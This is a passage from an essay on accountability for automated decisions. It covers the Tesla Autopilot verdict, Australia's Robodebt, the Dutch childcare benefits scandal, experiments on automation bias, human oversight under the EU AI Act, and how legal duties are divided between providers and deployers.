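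McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum, so he owes nothing more for his 67% of the fault. Tesla, with a third of the fault, therefore faces nearly all of the judgment. Tesla says it will owe only $172 million even if it loses its appeal, because the two sides agreed before the trial to limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. The plaintiffs say the limit was three times all the compensatory damages, Michigan Public (2025) reports, and the $200 million in punitive damages is well below that.

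Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla took the case to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Supporters of the company filed briefs there in July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis, since punitive damages are for wrongdoing and the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But the 33% measures how much Tesla contributed to the crash, while punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla behaved. A company can behave very badly and still contribute less than a driver who was not looking at the road. The foundation's better argument is that Tesla did nothing reprehensible.

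The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Business groups object that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) recorded the groups' brief, so the punitive award and even Tesla's 33% share of the fault could still change.

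### How people divide blame with a machine

Elish worked from historical cases, but psychologists have since tested whether people blame the human more. For *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues had participants read about cars that had killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it. In others, only the second driver made a mistake, by taking over when the main driver was doing well. When both had made a mistake, participants blamed the machine less than the human. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient with faulty cars, and suggested that legislators set the standards instead.

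A 2022 study by Niek Beckers and colleagues, *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, is even closer to Elish's idea. Participants recognised that automation had left the driver less able to prevent the crash, but still put most of the blame on the driver.

Other results are evidence against her view. When only one of Awad's two drivers had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, even if it was the machine. Matija Franklin and colleagues compared an automated car with a human driver in the same situation in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021). Participants blamed the automated car more, whether the situation was harder for a machine or for a person. Peng Liu and Yong Du likewise found in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022) that people judged a crash more harshly if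 the automation had caused it than if the human had.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Franklin's participants compared two different crashes, and people may well hold machines to a higher standard in that comparison. Elish's claim is about a single crash in which human and machine both failed, and the evidence on such crashes mostly supports her. All of the experiments used short written stories, though, while the Miami jurors heard weeks of evidence. The jurors assigned 67% of the fault to the driver, which fits Awad's pattern, but they also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on the manufacturer, which was not lenient. The experiments also explain little about the Tempe case, where a prosecutor made the decisive choice.

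### Robodebt

In both crashes it was clear which human was nearest to the harm, but in Australia's Robodebt scheme there was no such person. The Department of Human Services developed the scheme, Scott Morrison initiated it as social services minister, and the government adopted it in the 2015 budget to recover overpaid benefits. It involved no machine learning, and its central step was an arithmetic division. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* calls it a cautionary tale for AI but not an AI system.

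Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office's data often gave only a total for a longer period, so the system spread that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 between July and December and claimed no benefits. She then lost her job, claimed benefits from January to June, and truthfully reported no income. The system divided A$26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights and assigned A$1,000 to each, so she appeared to have hidden A$13,000 over the 13 fortnights when she claimed benefits.

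She then had to explain the discrepancy, perhaps with payslips from several years earlier. If she could not, the department decided she owed a debt. It could take the money from her later benefits, tax refund or bank account, and it also used private debt collectors. The error was easy to see. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

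Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). When the court returned to the case in 2026, the judge referred to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

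Many bodies were supposed to be watching Robodebt, including an ombudsman, an information commissioner, an office that oversees government lawyers, and a tribunal that hears appeals. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) reproduces a passage in which Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into the scheme, found it disheartening that none of them had hindered it. In her report of July 2023, Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The prime minister, Albanese, quoted those words in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* on the day he received her report. Holmes also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

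### The accountability sink

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies, a former Bank of England economist, describes what he calls accountability sinks. These are arrangements in which decisions are set by a rule or system, so no person has to take responsibility for them, and the people affected cannot reach anyone with the power to change them. One of his examples dates from 1999, when airline staff at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport put 440 squirrels through a shredder because the animals had arrived without the right papers. The staff were following instructions, the airline was following a government order, and the officials were applying a general policy.

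Complaints about Robodebt went unheeded in at least two places. Front-line staff raised concerns, but their superiors did not listen, as the Australian Public Service Commission later acknowledged. The tribunal that heard appeals repeatedly rejected income averaging as a basis for a debt, but its rulings helped only the people who had appealed, and the scheme continued for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing significant first-instance decisions in social security appeals and setting up a system to bring important ones to the attention of senior officials. Without these measures, a department could lose repeatedly on the same point without ever having to change its policy.

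A sink of this kind hides responsibility but does not remove it. Robodebt was not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because its arithmetic was predictable. As the AI researcher Anton van den Hengel said, automating human decisions magnifies their effect, "but they remain human decisions" (quoted in Bushell-Embling, 2023, *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures*). Some officials had even deliberately avoided knowing the facts. The Australian Public Service Commission criticised emails with phrases such as "we need to discuss", which kept awkward facts out of writing so that someone could later deny having known them.

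### What happened to the officials

In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy approved a A$112 million settlement over Robodebt, on top of refunds. He saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to think it was a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission later produced more evidence that they had known. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Jonathan Beach allowed the claimants to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, a deliberate or reckless abuse of official power, and approved a further A$475 million. The government settled that claim before any court tried it.

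Consequences for individuals were much smaller. The Public Service Commission examined 16 people and found that 12 had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. It named two former heads of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. Campbell had caused averaging to resume in 2017 when she knew, or ought to have known, that the debts were potentially inaccurate. Leon had misrepresented the department's legal position to the ombudsman in 2019. Neither could be penalised, because both had left. Four serving officials received sanctions, which ranged from reprimands and fines to demotions, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Executive summary*. Those who had resigned or retired must disclose the findings if asked when seeking public service work within five years.

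The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. The NACC's inspector found that decision flawed because the commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. In March 2026, after a new investigation, the NACC announced in *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials of another department while they prepared a Cabinet submission in 2015, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison, who had since been prime minister. It blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure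 to realise that the advice was misleading, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted as a result of this investigation. They made their most important admissions in evidence to the commission, and the law prevents prosecutors from using that evidence in a criminal trial. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that without that evidence there would be reasonable doubt. A forum that can compel people to explain themselves may therefore make it harder for another forum to punish them. This is a real drawback, but the public probably would not have learned as much if the two officials had been free to stay silent.

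Taxpayers paid nearly all of the costs. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, which is more than the government ever claimed from the people it pursued. About 125,000 registered claimants will share the new compensation. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028 for their money, nearly nine years after the scheme ended.

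### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

No minister lost their job when the court approved the first Robodebt settlement. Bill Shorten (2021), then an opposition politician, contrasted this with the Netherlands, where the whole government had stepped down over a similar scandal.

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. After a fraud scandal in 2013, politicians wanted tougher checks. The authority had built a risk-scoring model that, unlike Robodebt, used machine learning. It learned from earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, gave each new application a score, and sent the riskiest to an official for review. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) showed that one of the factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The official who received a high-scoring application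 could not see why it had scored so highly.

The model only chose whom to check, and the worst harm came from what officials did next. If parents had missed a signature or failed to pay a small part of their own contribution, officials could demand the whole year's benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros. They labelled many parents as fraudsters and refused them payment plans. An early estimate was that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the state has since recognised many more. Families lost homes and jobs, and authorities took more than a thousand of their children into care, although it is disputed how many of those placements resulted from the debts.

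Parliament and the courts should have acted as a check, but parliament had passed the strict law, and the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of it until 2019. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, the tax authority, parliament and the courts. No single official stood out because so many institutions were at fault.

Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021, but an election was already due two months later. Rutte's party won it, and he led the next government too. A few politicians faced greater consequences. Menno Snel, the junior minister in charge of benefits, had already resigned in 2019, and Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, gave up the leadership of the Labour Party. But prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, and no official stood trial.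 The data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data, but this moved money from one part of the state to another. Recognised victims are entitled to at least €30,000 each, and taxpayers are also covering that cost, which runs to billions of euros.

### Four outcomes compared

| | Uber | Tesla | Robodebt | Dutch benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who built it | Uber, on a Volvo | Tesla | Department of Human Services | Tax authority |
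| Who chose to use it | Uber | The driver | Ministers and officials | Ministers and officials |
| Who was watching | One operator | The driver | Ombudsman, tribunal and others | Officials, courts, parliament |
| Who was punished | The operator | Tesla, subject to appeal | Four serving officials, mildly | No official in court; the government resigned |
| Who paid | Uber | The driver by settlement; Tesla if it loses | Taxpayers | Taxpayers |

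In Tempe, blame went to the nearest individual, and in Miami it was divided. In the two benefits scandals it stayed mostly with institutions. Four famous cases cannot establish a general rule, but the seriousness of the harm does not explain the difference. Vasquez received a criminal sentence for letting her phone distract her during a single drive. Nobody has received one for either benefits scandal, although together they hurt hundreds of thousands of people over several years and after repeated warnings.

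The kind of forum better explains who is held to account. A criminal court needs a defendant whose own conduct meets the definition of a crime, so prosecutions tend to fall on people near the end of the chain of events. A civil jury can assign a percentage of the fault to everyone involved, and it can hold a company responsible for its design decisions without identifying the engineer who made them. A public inquiry can trace a failure through a whole government, but by the time it finishes, the people it identifies may have retired.

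Who is held to account also depends on what can be proved. Uber had installed a camera that recorded where Vasquez was looking, but there was no such recording of the meeting where the company decided to take the second operator out of the car.

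## Does a human overseer keep anyone accountable?

Lawmakers often respond to the risk of bad automated decisions by requiring a person to check them. This overseer watches an AI system at work or reviews its output case by case, and can stop or overrule it. In Bovens's terms this is control rather than accountability, because nobody has to explain anything to the overseer. Oversight may still help a forum by giving it a person to question, but whether the overseer is the right person depends on what she was able to do.

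### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes hiring software. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The overseers must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
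- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example from a camera image. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

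Article 14 mainly obliges the developer to make oversight possible. Under Article 26, the deployer must appoint competent overseers and suspend the system if it has reason to think the system poses a risk. Reed and colleagues point out that most of the deployer's duties are about having a process, so the deployer guarantees that monitoring exists but not that it will prevent harm. Article 14 uses the word "effectively" but does not specify what share of errors an overseer should catch. It requires only that overseers be aware of automation bias, and awareness may not be enough to resist it. None of this applies before December 2027, because an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

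### Green's two objections

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the EU's data protection law does. Others require that officials be free to depart from the machine's advice. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight, but none of these defines the term.

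Green's first objection is that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. An official who approves everything without reading it can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions. Officials who use their discretion often use it badly. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrule risk scores, but often to detain defendants whose scores favored release. Explaining the algorithm's reasoning can make matters worse by increasing people's trust in wrong advice. Green attributes much of this to agencies buying an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then asking the same staff to catch its mistakes.

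The second objection is that oversight rules make flawed tools look legitimate. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score is useless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and that a court should not show judges a score it doesn't trust enough to let it change a sentence.

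Oversight rules also move blame towards junior staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief and the three companies behind the technology all blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough but holds the chief and the companies more responsible, since they chose to put such a tool into use. A policy that relies on the last person to catch every error sets that person up as a moral crumple zone, taking the blame when the system fails.

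Green's evidence is more mixed than the conclusion suggests. One evaluation Green cites found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. But the objection about blame would hold even if overseers did their job well, because the agency would still have to justify using the tool. Green would require agencies to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and to win public approval before using the algorithm.

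### What happens when the advice is wrong

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

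A third of the participants chose alone. Another third got recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest got them from a "generic" AI that used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic AI and the fair AI equally often. Those who chose alone favoured women, but those with the generic AI discriminated against them. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the Commission, warned that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

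But the participants often went against the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. An overseer can evidently distrust an AI system and still pass on its prejudices, because distrust helps only if the overseer rejects bad advice more often than good advice. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

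Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, measured how well people tell good advice from bad. They gave 45 difficult questions about food stamps to 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits, who help clients apply but do not decide claims. Those who worked unaided got 49% right. The others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers set at levels between 53% and 100%.

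The best chatbots raised the caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points, and the worst raised it by 8. But on questions where the chatbot's suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell by about 18 points, from an unaided level of 38%. On easy questions, which at least three-quarters of unaided caseworkers answered correctly, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. The caseworkers' impressions of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They also spent about as long on each question as colleagues without a chatbot, so they do not seem to have added a check to their usual work. A manager who truthfully reports that staff do better with such a chatbot could still be mistaken in thinking that the staff protect clients from its errors.

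Training does not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That half scored 73%, against 85% for those with error-free advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The comparison group had correct advice rather than none, so part of the difference may come from losing useful help and not from being misled.

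Experience helps human overseers catch AI mistakes, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

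Rewards for accuracy also help only partly. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), with 876 participants, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 20 points without stakes and about 13 with them. This modestly supports the idea that people take more care when they expect consequences. But the advice made participants much less willing to admit that they did not know, whatever the stakes, and an overseer who never admits doubt is unlikely to refer a case to anyone else.

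### Where oversight helped

Some designs have improved on these results. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light and a score for each recommendation, with the score averaged across three models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though with so few participants the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

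Unlike overseers in the other experiments, these physicians had a separate reason to doubt one particular recommendation. A doctor given only a general warning that AI makes mistakes would not know which of the six to distrust. But the method depends on the other models detecting what the first one missed, and models may miss the same errors. The method also shifts much of the checking from the doctor to more software, so a hospital that used the method would have to answer for the quality of the traffic light as well.

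The way a system presents its advice also affects how often people follow it when it is wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, some unaided and others with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possibilities adopted the top one 63% to 80% of the time. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning followed the wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, and those who saw little more than a bare answer did so 25% to 31% of the time. A list of five may look complete and discourage doctors from considering other diagnoses.

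Step-by-step reasoning also produced the best results overall, 12 points above unaided radiologists, which seems to contradict Green's doubts about explanations. Part of the gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The format kept its advantage when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but not when they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. Other kinds of explanation have done less well. *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on AI safety in healthcare, cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI cut accuracy by 11.3 points and image-based explanations gave no significant protection.

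### Forty wrong decisions with a signature

Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 benefit claims a day and gets 50 of them wrong. One official reviews every claim, which gives her about 29 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without breaks. If she catches one error in five, 40 wrong decisions go out each day with her signature on them.

Her corrections help only if she rarely overturns correct decisions. If she overturns just 1% of the 950 correct ones, she adds nine or ten errors and cancels almost all the benefit of her corrections.

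Her employer may not notice how few of the system's errors she catches. Its records show that she overrode the system in 10 of 1,000 cases (ignoring any correct decisions she wrongly changed). The records would look the same if the system were wrong in only 1.25% of cases and she caught 80% of its errors. To tell which is true, the employer needs to know the right answers for some of the claims. It could have a second team thoroughly check a random sample, or mix in claims with known errors, as airport security does when it inserts fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners watch.

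It could also give her fewer cases. Suppose a warning signal picks out the 100 most doubtful claims, and these include 30 of the 50 errors. With nearly five minutes for each claim, she might catch four in five of those 30 errors.

| | Reviews all 1,000 claims | Reviews 100 flagged claims |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each claim | 29 seconds | Nearly 5 minutes |
| Errors she catches | 10 | 24 |
| Wrong decisions with her signature | 40 | 6 |
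| Wrong decisions without a signature | 0 | 20 |

The numbers are invented, and the second arrangement would not work with a poor warning signal. But in this example it lets fewer errors through and shows more accurately who decided what. The official never saw the 20 errors, so nobody can claim she approved them. They resulted from the agency's decision to let the system handle those claims alone, and the agency has to defend that decision. Under the first arrangement, it could instead point each of the 40 claimants to an official's signature.

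### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons had to explain why it was not enough for a person to sign off or press a button. The British group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The phrase attracted wide support partly because it was vague, and Green notes there was still no consensus on what it required.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons for acting or not acting, and to the facts that bear on them. A landmine fails this condition because it explodes under a child just as it does under an enemy soldier, even if the soldiers who laid it had good reason to spare children.

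The second condition, tracing, requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must know what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must understand that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. An officer who launches a weapon after a ten-minute briefing might not qualify, even if the weapon works perfectly.

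Neither condition requires a human to approve each action. A self-driving car that brakes for a pedestrian could satisfy both while its passenger sleeps, if someone at the manufacturer understands the car well enough. The official with 29 seconds for each claim approves every decision, but she probably doesn't understand the system, and it may ignore facts that any sensible official would consider. The theory can distinguish these two cases, which is its main advantage over laws that only require a human somewhere in the process.

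The theory is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. If a commander wants speed and a lawyer wants caution, the tracking condition does not by itself settle whose reasons the weapon should follow. Even when one person understands the system, a court may not be able to hold them legally responsible.

Governments have not turned the idea into binding law. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose guiding principles keep responsibility with humans, held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. On 20 November they agreed that their expert group would continue drafting rules until 2028, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). They did not agree to begin negotiating a new protocol, and they left the expert group to recommend whether the rules should be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots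 agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also blames those two countries. For at least the next two years, these talks are unlikely to give courts a binding definition of how much control a commander must have.

### Oversight that loosens in stages

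A pilot in Utah uses much more concrete oversight. Under the state-approved scheme, which began on 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the terms in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

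This design avoids some of the problems above. The physician examines the most cases at the start, when least is known about the system, and never has to approve thousands at speed. The short list limits the damage from a mistake that gets through. The terms also specify when a doctor has approved a prescription and when the system has issued it without prior approval.

The thresholds depend only on the number of patients, though, and 100 is not many. Suppose the system makes a serious mistake with one patient in 100, and the physician notices every one. There is still a more than one in three chance that the first 100 patients will include no such mistake. The chance of seeing none in 500 is below 1%, so the second stage is a much stronger test, but by then the physician is reviewing prescriptions that patients already have. Both stages could easily miss rarer mistakes. A threshold that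 also depended on the number of errors found would be better evidence that the system was ready to work independently. The physicians' ability to spot mistakes needs testing too, since the experiments give little reason to assume it.

### When is it fair to blame the overseer?

Writers on this subject largely agree about what an overseer needs. Reed and colleagues list visibility, expertise, authority and practical capacity to act. *From model failure to system harm* cites recent work with a similar list for clinicians, which includes "cognitive space", or room to think. These lists amount to time, information, authority and training, and the experiments suggest what each should involve.

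An overseer needs enough time to reach an independent view of the case. She also needs information that could reveal an error, such as the original documents or a warning about that particular case, because the system's output may look just as convincing when it is wrong. She must also be able to use her authority in practice. The recruiters and lenders in the European experiment were free to override the AI, but the interviews suggest that in a real job many would put their employer's interests first. An overseer whose manager complains about every delay has less authority than her job description gives her. Training should include practice on cases with known errors and feedback on which ones she missed, since the physicians in Pakistan were still vulnerable to AI errors after 20 hours of instruction.

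A forum can still ask an overseer who lacks one of these what she did and why. But if she lacked the time or information to find an error, any blame for missing it belongs to whoever designed the job. Even an overseer with all four will miss some errors, so a single miss doesn't prove carelessness.

The recruiter in the hiring example has 48 seconds for each application, assuming a four-hour afternoon, and isn't shown the reasons for the ranking. A forum should therefore direct most of its questions about oversight to the employer. It would have more to ask the recruiter if the employer had given her a full day to read 30 low-ranked CVs, shown her the reasons for the rankings, trained her on known mistakes and let her add anyone to the shortlist. If she then marked all 30 as read without opening them, she would deserve blame for what she missed.

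## How can duties be assigned before anything goes wrong?

The recruiter's position would be fairer if someone had decided, before the first CV arrived, who had to test the tool, who had to train her and who had to check her work. Rule-makers have tried four ways of assigning such duties in advance.

| Approach | Examples | Who must answer | Excuse it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties by role | EU AI Act | Provider and deployer, each for its own duties | "That was the other firm's job" |
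| Named people inside a firm | EU code of practice, UK finance rules | Managers with written responsibilities | "I thought a colleague was handling it" |
| One designated company | UK and Californian rules on driverless cars | The company that holds the permit | "Nobody was driving" |
| Review before work starts | China's ethics reviews, Canada's impact assessments | The organisation that wants to build or use the system | "It never occurred to us" |

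### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk system, so the hiring tool is covered. The software company is the tool's provider because it developed the tool and sells it under its own name. *Article 16* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the provider's duties. Before selling the tool, the company must assess whether the tool meets the Act's requirements, sign a declaration that it does, and register it in an EU database. The company must also put its name and address on the product, keep technical documents and logs, correct faults, and prove compliance if an authority asks.

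Article 17 also requires a written quality management system, scaled to the size of the firm. It must include procedures for testing the tool before, during and after development. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 17*, it must also contain "an accountability framework" that sets out what managers and other staff are responsible for.

As the deployer, the employer must appoint competent overseers, follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool, and ensure that any data it controls are relevant and representative. It must also keep the logs for at least six months and warn the provider and the authorities if the tool seems dangerous. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* also requires it to inform people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them, so the rejected applicant would at least learn that software was involved.

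This division settles one dispute in the hiring example, because the software company can no longer assume that the employer will test the combination of model and scoring scheme. It is less clear who should have anticipated that a recruiter would stop reading after the 20th name. If the instructions tell recruiters to read a sample of low-ranked CVs, an employer that ignores them has broken the rules. If the instructions don't mention it, the employer has probably complied, and the remaining question is whether the software company should have foreseen how busy recruiters would use a ranked list.

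Many deployers don't realize that they have duties of their own. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a consultant reports that firms often read the list of provider duties and conclude "That is the vendor's job".

### When a customer becomes the provider

Fixed roles would be easy to escape if a firm could buy an approved system, change it and still call itself a mere customer. Article 25 closes off this route. In the version amended in July 2026, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a firm takes on all the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

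- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system
- substantially modifies a high-risk system
- gives another system, such as a general-purpose chatbot, a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or changes the purpose the provider assessed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies this definition to a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's HR department starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. Together, these changes probably make the retailer the provider of a new system, which it must then assess from the beginning.

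Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it each year on recent applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off and change the scoring weights through a settings page the vendor supplied. The vendor might replace the language model with a newer one. Any of these changes could affect who gets an interview. Whether they count as substantial depends partly on what the vendor wrote in its original assessment, so a vendor that describes its product broadly does more of the work at the start and leaves its customers less to do later. Schnurr also suggests checking periodically whether minor updates have added up to a major one.

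The paper comes from a think-tank series supported by companies including Apple and Microsoft, and it favours exempting routine updates from new assessments. That would be convenient for vendors, but if every correction to a biased scoring scheme required a new assessment, firms would put off making corrections.

Two gaps in Article 25 look more serious. When a customer becomes the provider, the original provider stops being responsible for that particular system, yet Schnurr finds that the customer has no direct duty to tell the original provider what it has done. A retailer that doesn't realise it has become the provider won't do the assessment, and the vendor may not know that one is needed.

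The other gap concerns information. The original provider now has to give the new one technical documentation, access for testing, and an account of known limitations and failure modes. In the earlier example, testers at the model firm reported that their model marked down second-language writers, but the firm didn't share the report with anyone outside. If the software company had built its tool on the firm's finished chatbot, the new duty would cover that report. If it licensed only the model, the two firms would have to specify in a written agreement what information the software company needs. But the duty to co-operate doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use may therefore be enough to let the firm withhold the report, although a supplier might still have to help under the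 separate rule on written agreements.

In one common situation, an employer gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant, and people in HR begin using it to summarise CVs and compare candidates, although no manager decided to buy a hiring tool. Whether this makes the employer a provider is unsettled. If it does, thousands of firms would become providers by accident, but if it doesn't, an employer could avoid the duties by never buying a proper hiring tool.

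### The postponed timetable

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and other stand-alone systems (National Law Review, 2026). For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

Systems already on sale before the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). This gives a vendor some reason to sell its hiring tool before December 2027 and then leave the design alone, when the law should encourage vendors to monitor their systems and correct faults.

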